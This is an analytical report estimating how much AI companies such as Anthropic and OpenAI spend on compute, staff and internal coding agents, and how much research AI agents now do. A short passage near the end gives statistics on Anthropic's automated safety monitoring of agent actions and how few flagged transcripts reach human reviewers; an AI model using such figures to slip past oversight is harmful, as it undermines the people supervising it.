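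Without the donation charges, compute would have been 64 per cent of third-quarter expenses. If the short-term compute cost 50 per cent more than the same capacity under a long contract, $1.7bn of the $5.0bn was a premium for getting it quickly. Removing that premium as well would lower the share to 59 per cent. A company that pays more for the same chips looks more capital-intensive even if its research is unchanged.

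### Epoch's breakdown of three companies

Estimating research spending from these company-wide totals requires separating the compute that improves models from the compute that serves customers. Epoch AI did this for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese figures come from the detailed prospectuses for the two companies' January 2026 share listings.

Anthropic had not yet published its accounts, so Epoch worked from reports in *The Information*, a technology news site. Towards the end of 2025 the company was projecting revenue of $4.5bn and a loss of $5.2bn before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which implies expenses of $9.7bn. It had spent $4.1bn on training models, which Epoch treated as its research compute. A gross margin of 40 per cent implied that serving customers cost 60 per cent of revenue, or $2.7bn. That left $2.9bn for staff and everything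 else. Epoch describes its Anthropic estimates as somewhat speculative.

| Spending in $m | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | counted with staff | 86 | 48 |
| Research compute as a share of research compute and staff | 59% at least | 75% | 72% |
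| The same share with other costs included | 59% | 51% | 60% |

The Chinese companies appear considerably more capital-intensive than Anthropic because the Anthropic figure counts marketing, offices and every other cost as staff costs, while theirs leave these other costs out. Including them lowers the capital share to 51 per cent for MiniMax and 60 per cent for Z.ai, which removes the apparent gap. Neither method is quite right, since some of these other costs presumably support research and many do not.

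The staff figures also cover the whole company, so they understate the capital share of research. If researchers and their engineers accounted for half the staff costs, the capital share would be 86 per cent at MiniMax and 84 per cent at Z.ai.

Anthropic's later disclosures only partly support Epoch's estimate. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8bn for 2025. Revenue was $4.585bn, so expenses must have exceeded $12.6bn, almost $3bn more than Epoch had inferred.

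The missing money is more likely to be stock pay than compute. Company projections of this kind often leave out a good deal of stock pay, and the loss that Epoch started from probably did too. Epoch's two compute figures add up to $6.8bn for the year. Anthropic recorded $4.38bn of compute and infrastructure costs in the first nine months, which would leave $2.4bn for the last quarter, a plausible increase from $2.05bn in the third. If the whole difference belongs with staff and other costs, Anthropic's share for 2025 falls from 59 to about 41 per cent. The lower figure still includes lawyers' pay and office leases as research costs.

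### A rough range for Anthropic in 2026

Epoch's method doesn't apply directly to 2026. If serving customers had still cost 60 per cent of revenue, Anthropic would have spent $9.8bn on it in the first half of the year, more than its entire compute bill. Serving costs must have fallen sharply relative to revenue.

The range of possible capital shares is wide. The table below shows the capital share if serving customers cost either 20 or 40 per cent of the first half's $16.3bn in revenue, and if either half or all of the personnel costs were for research. These values are illustrative, and the table excludes other costs.

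| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Half of personnel costs are research | All personnel costs are research |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers takes 20% of revenue | 78% | 64% |
| Serving customers takes 40% of revenue | 61% | 44% |

The difference matters to anyone who uses the capital share as an estimate of the output elasticity of compute. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, doubling Anthropic's research labour with compute unchanged would raise research effort by nearly half if the share is 44 per cent, but by only about a sixth if it is 78 per cent.

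The comparison with the previous year is a little more certain. Applying Epoch's 60 per cent to the first half of 2025 gives about $1.6bn of research compute, or 75 per cent of combined spending on research compute and all personnel. For the first half of 2026 this share was at most 74 per cent, even if serving customers had cost nothing, and between 44 and 64 per cent under the more realistic assumptions in the table. So Anthropic's research compute almost certainly grew more slowly than its total payroll. The true capital share of research may have fallen by less, or not at all, if most of the new payroll went to salespeople and other staff outside research.

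### OpenAI's research budget

OpenAI's accounts are more useful in one respect, because they separate research and development from sales, administration and the cost of serving customers. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives figures from audited documents that the *Financial Times* independently verified. OpenAI spent $7.81bn on research and development in 2024 and $19.18bn in 2025. These totals are close to the denominator that Chan and colleagues propose.

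The numerator, spending on research compute, is harder to find. Epoch has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5bn on it in 2024, which would make the company's capital share 64 per cent. The share is approximate because it combines Epoch's estimate with figures from the accounts. An error of $0.5bn in the estimate would move it by six percentage points.

The documents give more direct evidence for 2025, when OpenAI paid Microsoft, then its main supplier of computing power, $10.59bn for research and development. Zitron believes this was most likely the cost of training models. If it was all spent on compute, and no other supplier provided any, the capital share was 55 per cent.

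OpenAI used other suppliers, so 55 per cent is probably too low. Microsoft received about 81 per cent of what OpenAI spent on serving customers ($6.05bn of $7.5bn). If it also received 81 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute, that spending totalled about $13.1bn and the capital share was 68 per cent. Applying that percentage to research is a guess, since a company can easily train models with one supplier and serve customers with another.

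OpenAI's capital share could therefore have risen or fallen between 2024 and 2025. It would have stayed at 64 per cent if $1.7bn of the $8.6bn that did not go to Microsoft paid for compute from other suppliers. The research budget grew about 2.5-fold in a year, and both compute and the remaining costs must have grown a great deal.

Much of this spending involved no cash. OpenAI's accounts show a 2025 operating loss of $20.9bn. 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on these accounts, cites a person familiar with them who put the loss at $8bn after excluding stock pay, Microsoft compute credits and other non-cash costs, so these items came to around $13bn. Counting only cash could make the capital share quite different, either higher or lower, because the excluded items include both staff and compute costs.

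The credits also weaken the link between spending and productivity, which holds only if a company could have spent the money on either compute or staff. OpenAI cannot pay researchers with credits that it can redeem only for Microsoft's compute. It may therefore have used more compute than it would have bought with unrestricted cash, and its capital share would then overstate how much one per cent more compute adds to research.

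### Final training runs are a small part of the bill

Epoch's figures from March 2026 suggest that final training runs, which produce new models, explain only a minor part of a high capital share. Epoch put these runs at 9.6 per cent of research compute at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. For OpenAI in 2024, that is about $480m of the estimated $5bn.

Leaving out the runs that train models for release lowers the capital share only slightly. OpenAI's figure for 2024 would fall from 64 to 62 per cent. If Epoch's fractions apply to the periods in its spending breakdown, MiniMax's would fall from 75 to 70 per cent and Z.ai's from 72 to 69 per cent.

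The rest of the compute goes to experiments, training data, models that never reach customers, runs that fail and have to start again and, more recently, agents.

The use of agents can hardly explain OpenAI's figure for 2024, however. Whitfill and Wu thought it reasonable to assume that AI did no research work before 2025. Even if that is slightly too strict, people devised nearly all the experiments that OpenAI paid for in 2024, and compute still accounted for almost two thirds of the research budget. A modern AI company can therefore be expected to have a capital share of 60 or 70 per cent without any automation of research, and the same share in 2026 would not be evidence that AI has taken over the work.

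### Whether the share is growing

The capital share of AI research has risen over the longer term. Most of the recent company figures are well above the 29 to 44 per cent that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated for an efficient computer-vision laboratory in the decade to 2021. In Whitfill and Wu's records for four companies, labour's share of spending also fell in the years up to 2024.

The evidence since then is much less clear:

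| Company and period | Estimated capital share | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 64% | Research compute is an outside estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 55% to 68% | Payments to suppliers other than Microsoft |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 41% to 59% | Stock pay, and non-research costs counted as labour |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 44% to 78% | Cost of serving customers, and number of researchers |
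| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 51% to 75% | Treatment of other costs |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 60% to 72% | Treatment of other costs |

The table doesn't show a rise since 2024, but the ranges are wide enough that there could have been one of ten percentage points or more. The estimates for different companies also don't form a single series, because they differ in what they include.

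The capital share depends on prices as well as quantities, so compute can grow much faster than staff without the capital share rising. Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI are about 3.7-fold a year for compute and 2.3-fold for staff. If each unit of compute became 30 per cent cheaper every year, spending on compute would grow only 2.6-fold a year, and a 13 per cent annual rise in pay would keep the share constant. At Anthropic, the cost of an employee has recently risen much faster than that.

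Contracts for future compute suggest that its share of combined spending on compute and staff will rise. Anthropic has committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and Sacra reports that $69.8bn falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. In the third quarter the company was spending on compute at an annual rate of $39bn. If its annual compute costs rose to $69.8bn, its personnel costs would have to reach about $25bn a year, roughly four times their rate in the first half of 2026, for compute to stay at 74 per cent of the combined total.

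Such a rise could still have several causes. Some of the capacity is for customers, and a company may make contract payments in a different period from the one in which it records the expense. Anthropic also intends to replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, which would lower what it pays per chip.

### The part that replaces researchers

These accounts do not separate compute spent on agents from compute spent on experiments. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1bn on research compute and $2.9bn on other costs in 2025, which gives a capital share of 59 per cent. If agents had used a tenth of that compute, the assistance share would have been about 6 per cent. If they had used half, it would have been 29 per cent, with no change in the capital share.

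Recent changes in pay make the accounts even harder to interpret. A company's pay could rise because AI agents make good researchers more valuable, because investors have become more optimistic about the company, or because a competitor is trying to hire its staff. Any of these would increase personnel costs relative to compute, as happened at Anthropic.

Anthropic's management evidently expects AI to matter a great deal to its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a business plan built on AI that improves AI. Rijo reports that in the amended version, the company warns investors that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company bases this warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. Investors cannot check the claim against the compute bill, because the bill combines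 agents with experiments, training runs and customers' requests. They would at least need to know how much of the compute Anthropic's own agents use and what the agents do with it.

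## What AI companies spend on AI agents for their own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how much the company's research staff use coding agents, a kind of detail missing from Anthropic's accounts. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

Both amounts are at API prices, the public rates that outside developers pay for each token (a word or part of a word) that a model reads or writes. The amounts cover most of the staff's agent use. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

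The company also measured how long its agents ran. In mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. That is about 25 hours of agent time per person per working day, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person in the organisation.

### How fast usage has grown

Most of this happened within a few months. Willison's *Research acceleration* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's report, describes a chart of the median researcher's daily use. The investor Tunguz gives a value from late March, and *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives one for July.

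| 2026 | Median researcher's daily use, at API prices |
|---|---|
| February | close to $0 |
| Late March | $14 |
| April | about $50 |
| June | about $150 |
| July | $162 |
| Mid-August | more than $600 |

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an October entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Emberson estimates the growth rate with breakpoint fits. These fits join several straight lines on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line represents steady exponential growth, to estimate when the growth rate changed. The monthly doubling therefore describes only recent growth, after a change in the rate.

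The values in the table imply a similar growth rate. The median rose 43-fold from $14 in late March to $600 in mid-August, doubling about every 26 days. But it hardly changed between June and July, then nearly quadrupled in about a month. Willison guesses that this happened because researchers had gained access to GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. If so, part of the apparent growth rate comes from a single jump, and it is hard to tell a jump from a lasting change in the trend by fitting a line to a few months of data.

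Growth may have slowed since. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. If usage at the 90th percentile had doubled every month from $7,000 a day in mid-August, it would have reached $56,000 by mid-November. A rise to $23,000 over those three months is a doubling every seven or eight weeks. The two figures may not describe the same group, but if "top researchers" means fewer than one in ten, growth at the 90th percentile was probably slower still.

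Token use has also increased greatly, and token counts don't depend on prices. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, uses records from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 13 times as many for the median employee in a legal role. Some of the growth in researchers' use is therefore part of a general move to agents across the company.

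### From usage to an assistance share

A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, adds a comparison of agent usage with the cost of human labour. OpenAI lists it among the inputs to research, separately from outputs such as experiments and lines of code. A ratio of this kind is most of what an outsider needs to calculate the assistance share:

$$
\text{assistance share}=\frac{\text{agent cost}}{\text{staff cost}}\times\frac{\text{staff cost}}{\text{all research spending}}
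$$

The August figures are enough for a rough estimate, but the calculation requires three assumptions.

Total spending depends on researchers' mean use, but OpenAI gives the median. Half of the researchers used at least $600 a day and a tenth used at least $7,000, so the mean was at least $940 even if the less active half used nothing. It was probably well above that. If usage follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that often fits quantities with a few very large values, the two published figures imply a mean of about $3,800, with the top tenth of researchers accounting for nearly three quarters of all usage. A mean of $2,000 a day is a reasonable compromise between this estimate and the $940 minimum.

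Agents' running time provides a rough check on the $2,000 estimate. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes a 30-day bill run up by Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI employee whose three-person team ran about 100 coding agents. Each agent cost about $435 a day, or $54 an hour if it ran for eight hours a day. At that rate, 25 hours of agent time per researcher would cost about $1,350 a day. Steinberger's agents mostly used an older model and may have run for more than eight hours a day, so this only shows that $2,000 is a plausible order of magnitude.

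For pay, the estimate uses Anthropic's cost per employee, which is more than $100,000 a month including shares. That is roughly $1.2m a year, or $5,000 for each of 240 working days. OpenAI's figure may be quite different. The last assumption is that compute made up 60 per cent of the research budget before agents became a noticeable expense, in line with the estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. This adds $7,500 a day per researcher for experiments, training and data.

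Agents then cost 40 per cent as much as staff. The total is $14,500 a day, and the assistance share is 14 per cent. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Assistance share |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Median use of $600 in place of the mean | 5% |
| Lowest possible mean, $940 | 7% |
| Mean from the lognormal curve, $3,800 | 23% |
| Pay of $600,000 a year instead of $1.2m | 24% |
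| Compute was 70% of the budget before agents | 11% |
| Researchers use agents every day of the year, weekends included | 20% |
| Experiments, training and data left out of the total | 29% |

Leaving out experiments doubles the agents' share to 29 per cent, but that is their share of spending on research labour alone. The figure is useful for studying how far agents have replaced or supplemented people. Calculating their share of the whole budget requires including spending on experiments.

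OpenAI's research budget suggests that 14 per cent is too high. The example assumes spending of $12,500 per researcher per day before agents, or $3m a year. At that rate, the $19.18bn that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025 would have paid for about 6,400 researchers, and the 2026 budget is presumably much larger. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. If the research budget grows 2.5-fold in 2026, as it did in 2025, to $48bn, and the research organisation has 3,000 people, agents at $2,000 per person per working day would cost $1.4bn a year, or 3 per cent of the budget.

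The headcount of 3,000 is illustrative, and a headcount of 6,000 would double the share to 6 per cent. The discrepancy may arise because OpenAI spends far more on experiments and pay per researcher than the example assumes. At API prices, the assistance share in mid-August was plausibly between 3 and 14 per cent, and the lower half of that range fits the accounts better.

The direction of change in the assistance share is much clearer than its level. If the mean was as far above the median in late March as in August, average use in late March was about $47 a day, and the method that gives 14 per cent for August gives 0.4 per cent for March. If average use then grew as fast as heavy users' use did up to November, the share would have reached about 10 per cent on the budget-based method and about a third on the other.

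### What the agents really cost

The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that the published figures value the agents' work at public API prices and don't disclose what it costs OpenAI to run. OpenAI does not pay those prices for its own use.

Those rates include a profit margin. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent about 60 per cent of its revenue on serving customers in 2025, and the proportion must have fallen sharply by 2026. If running an agent costs OpenAI 60 per cent of the API price, the $2,000 in the example becomes $1,200 and the assistance share falls from 14 to 9 per cent. If it costs 20 per cent, the share falls to 3 per cent. These figures are rough, because a company's overall margin also reflects subscriptions and free users.

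The public price of a job can also vary a lot with how someone runs it. Steinberger's bill was $1.3m for the month, but The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports it would have been about $300,000 with optimised settings. Someone who saw only the dollar amounts could mistake a change of settings for a fourfold change in the amount of work.

Economists would also object to using the running cost. They would count the opportunity cost, which is what the chip would have earned if the company hadn't used it to run an agent. If OpenAI is turning customers away for lack of capacity, $2,000 of agent use costs it close to $2,000 in lost sales, even if the electricity and the chip's rent come to only $1,200. If the chips would have stood idle overnight, the cost is little more than the electricity. If they would have run another experiment, the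 company gives up what it would have learned from that experiment.

An episode in August suggests that OpenAI's chips are seldom idle, because researchers who give up computing power in one place can use it elsewhere. For security reasons, the company restricted where its staff could run Astra. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures cover only reinforcement learning, but coding agents need the same kinds of chips.

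Scarcity raises the value of experiment compute too, so it would be a mistake to apply the higher price to agents alone. The 14 per cent estimate has this flaw, because it values agents at the retail price and experiments at what the company pays. Here is the same example with consistent prices, on the assumption that running costs are 60 per cent of API prices:

| Daily amounts per researcher | Agents | Staff | Other research compute | Assistance share |
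|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at API prices, other compute at cost | $2,000 | $5,000 | $7,500 | 14% |
| All compute at cost | $1,200 | $5,000 | $7,500 | 9% |
| All compute at what customers would pay | $2,000 | $5,000 | $12,500 | 10% |

Choosing between cost and opportunity cost makes little difference to the assistance share, as long as the same choice applies to all the compute. It matters more for comparing agents with staff. Agents cost 24 per cent as much as staff in the second row and 40 per cent in the third.

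The Rundown AI reports that safety monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference it covers. If OpenAI's usage figures exclude monitoring and all agent work needs it, $2,000 of agent use actually requires $2,400 of inference.

### Other companies

There is little comparable evidence from elsewhere, and Anthropic's accounts contain none. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports on adoption at Google and Meta, but not on cost. Google's management says AI writes around a quarter of the company's code, and Meta bases performance reviews partly on how much employees use AI.

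Landymore also quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, who said that for his deep-learning team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Deep-learning teams also use compute to train models, so he could be describing an ordinary capital share above 50 per cent rather than an assistance share well above OpenAI's. Most AI companies had a capital share above 50 per cent before agents were of much use.

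Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has proposed giving engineers tokens worth about half their base salary. An engineer with a base salary of $300,000 would get $150,000 of tokens a year, or $625 per working day. That is almost exactly what OpenAI's median researcher used in August, but less than a third of the $2,000 assumed for the average OpenAI researcher.

### Why agent hours and spending don't measure research

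OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent workdays per human research day counts only how long the agents ran, whether or not they succeeded. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, therefore rejects treating it as a measure of output, as some readers have done. Kahn (2026), for example, writes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that agents produce more than three days of research output for each day that people work.

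An hour of an agent's time can be worth more or less than an hour of a person's. An agent can read a large body of code in minutes, while a new employee might need a week. It can also spend eight hours watching a training run that a person would check four times between other jobs. That adds a full agent-workday to the total but saves perhaps twenty minutes of human work. OpenAI reports that monitoring runs was among the uses that grew notably between January and August, so monitoring may account for a significant part of the 3.1.

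Parallel work creates another difficulty. A researcher who isn't sure how to fix a bug can set four agents on it and keep the best answer. Together the agents work four times as long as one would have, but the result is still one fixed bug. Tunguz compares agents to a second and third shift at a factory with a scrap rate of 50 per cent. Taken literally, that would leave about 1.5 usable agent-workdays for each human one, and people would still have to identify the unusable half.

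Measuring spending has the advantage of giving less weight to cheap agents that do little. Under the theorem about cost-minimising companies, it could also be used to estimate what a few more agents would add to research. But the theorem applies only if someone compares what the last dollar spent on agents adds with what the last dollar spent on everything else adds, and it isn't obvious that anyone at OpenAI does. According to the AI education company SmarterX, OpenAI does not cap its employees' use. A researcher who pays nothing for an agent has reason to start one whenever it might help a little, even if the chips would be more useful in an experiment. The assistance share would then overstate what additional agents contribute.

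Some companies have encouraged such waste. 凤凰网 describes firms that ranked employees by how much AI they used, which led to "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible with little regard for results. By the summer of 2026, more companies had begun to doubt that the gains justified the expense. OpenAI's researchers may have better reasons for using agents, but a rise in their spending doesn't by itself show that they aren't tokenmaxxing too.

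Spending can also understate the agents' contribution. Even if a company divides its money perfectly, only the last dollar it spends on agents brings in about a dollar's worth of research. Earlier dollars may bring in much more. Suppose a researcher who costs $5,000 a day spends $600 on agents. For the first $100, they find a bug that would have taken the researcher half a day to find, which saves $2,500. For the other $500, they tidy code and save the researcher an hour, worth about $600, so they save about $3,100 in total. The company's usage records would look the same if the bug had been in a part of the program that nobody needed, but the agents would then have saved only the hour, worth about the $600 they cost.

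## How much of the research work AI does

Spending records show how heavily researchers use agents, but not which parts of the work the agents do. Anthropic has used its internal records to estimate the share of its research that AI leads, and OpenAI has used its own to examine what its researchers delegate to agents and how often the agents succeed.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's estimate comes from its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes figures that would let the public follow research inside AI companies. One of these figures is an index of research automation, based on a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels of self-driving for cars. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At the levels in between, AI first assists,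 then collaborates, then leads.

AI leads a task (AL4) if it completes most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. In an example from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 378 specific kinds of task, averaging about 40 sampled tasks each, and 164 broader groups. Claude then investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI they use, and a separate Claude judge assigned the automation levels. To turn the levels into a percentage of all research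 work, Anthropic weighted the tasks by human working time.

In August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at the level of collaboration or above, so at least 64 per cent was at the collaboration level. None of the work was fully autonomous.

This is a rapid change for six months, but a task may need to change only slightly to count towards it. If an engineer who used to approve each step of a data-cleaning job now approves only the result, the job moves from collaboration to AI-led. Its full weight then counts towards the 26 per cent, even if the engineer saves only a few minutes.

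### What the 26 per cent depends on

Anthropic used its own product to judge how much that product contributes, which is the method's obvious weakness. Using a separate copy of Claude as the judge is better than asking an agent to rate its own work, but both copies had the same training and may share blind spots. The records could also mislead a human judge, because an agent leaves a full log of what it did, while an engineer who works out the right approach on the way home leaves no record of it.

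Even a slightly lenient judge would noticeably inflate the 26 per cent figure for AI-led work, because so much of the work is collaborative, which is one level below. If the judge wrongly rated a tenth of the collaborative work as AI-led, the true figure would be about 19 per cent. If it instead rated a tenth of the AI-led work too low, the true figure would be 29 per cent, a smaller change because there is less AI-led work to misjudge.

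The low result for February makes it unlikely that the judge consistently promotes as much as a tenth of collaborative work, provided Anthropic rated both months in the same way. If half the work was already collaborative in February, a bias of that size would have put the index at 5 per cent or more. A bias that grows as agents produce longer and more impressive logs would be harder to detect. People could check for it by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal data so that they can monitor measures such as this one.

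The choice of weights is at least as important. "Human working time" could mean the hours that people spend on a task now or the hours it would take them without AI. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on code and 20 on planning, but now spends only 4 on code because AI leads it. AI leads 50 per cent of this work if tasks are weighted by the original hours, but 17 per cent (4 hours out of 24) if they are weighted by current hours. An index that used current hours would give less and less weight to the tasks that AI had automated most thoroughly.

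Neither version accounts for how important the work is. An hour spent deciding which model to train next may affect the company more than a hundred hours spent drawing charts. A sample from July also includes jobs that people took on only because agents had made them easy. If AI leads most of those jobs, they raise the index without replacing any work that people did before.

Software does nearly all of the routine safety monitoring of AI-led work at Anthropic, though engineers still check their own agents' results. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, according to 凤凰网, and an automatic system that looks for dangerous actions blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer.

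### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's records concern the agents' output, where Anthropic's index concerns the whole of the research work. By October the median OpenAI researcher was using agents worth $2,400 a day at API prices, four times the amount in mid-August. To find out what the agents were doing, OpenAI classified their tokens with another tool from Epoch, a taxonomy of AI research modelled on O*NET, a long-established system for classifying all kinds of work. It divides research into six phases:

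| Phase | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

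However, token counts probably understate how much planning agents do. An agent can recommend abandoning an experiment in one sentence, while the experiment's code may run to thousands of lines. Even if agents made half of a laboratory's decisions, planning would account for few of their tokens. The low figure is therefore only weak evidence that people still set the direction of research.

In interviews with OpenAI, its researchers criticised the agents' research judgement, The Rundown AI reports, and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said Codex had helped generate key pre-training insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

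Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an attempt to test research judgement directly. The company used 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It gave several models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

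These figures overstate the models' performance, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that scored 64 per cent on the first kind and 20 per cent on the second would beat the researcher about 42 per cent of the time. That is still a considerable improvement on the tools of a few years ago, which could only complete a line of code.

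Agents do much better at designing experiments once somebody has chosen the goal. In another test, Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

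AI agents also seem to have replaced some of the requests for help between colleagues at OpenAI, which saves time for both people. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues with failing experiments. OpenAI says that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team stopped holding the sessions to concentrate on improving its systems. Posts to one of the main technical support channels also declined.

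### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the jobs that researchers gave them. It grouped the jobs by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates of success without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
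| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Doubling an agent's success rate can much more than double the time it saves. Suppose a job takes a person three hours, writing the instructions and checking the agent's result takes half an hour, and the person has to do the job from scratch if the agent fails. Delegation then saves about 11 minutes on average at a success rate of 23 per cent, and about 53 minutes, nearly five times as much, at 46 per cent. For a six-hour job with the same overhead, the October rate of 35 per cent would save about an hour and a half, so longer jobs can be worth delegating even though agents fail at them more often.

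A failed attempt often leaves something useful, and a researcher can step in to save an attempt that would otherwise fail. According to OpenAI, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July involved at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would therefore leave out most of the successful tasks of that length.

OpenAI says it has met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents that finish about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone need a good deal of direction to meet that definition.

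Success also depends heavily on the type of work. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The overall rate could therefore rise just because researchers delegate more of what agents already do well. If 10 per cent of tasks were monitoring and the rest were inference code, the overall rate would be 30 per cent. If 40 per cent were monitoring, it would be 47 per cent.

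The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks at OpenAI changed between March and October, so part of the measured improvement may have come from better choices about what to delegate. But researchers who trust their agents could equally have given them harder jobs, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Agents might do worse on those, since work is often hardest to judge when nobody defined the goal clearly.

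A fixed test avoids the problem of a changing mix of tasks. Anthropic asks every new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The multiples depend on how inefficient the original program is, so they are weak evidence of how much faster real training could become. They do show that the models themselves improved, and that better delegation can't explain all of the progress.

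Anthropic also reports that, on real work, Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended coding tasks by May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, when the work would normally take two or three days. Anthropic's success rate is higher than OpenAI's, but the two are not directly comparable, because Anthropic sorted tasks by how clearly the engineer had specified them, OpenAI sorted them by time, and each company used its own AI judge.

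### More code and more experiments

OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter also rose during 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Codex use increased too, but the company's compute had also grown a great deal. If compute triples and each experiment needs the same amount as before, researchers can run three times as many experiments without any help from agents. A better test of the agents' effect would compare teams that had similar amounts of compute but used agents to different extents.

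Writing code depends less on compute, and Anthropic has published figures on it. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the merged code, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

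Together these figures suggest that agents mostly added to the code people wrote. If code per person is eight times its old level and at most 20 per cent of it comes from sources other than Claude, those sources produce up to 1.6 times the old level. But some of that is automatically generated code, and some is Claude's work that Anthropic's tracking missed, so engineers probably type less code than they used to.

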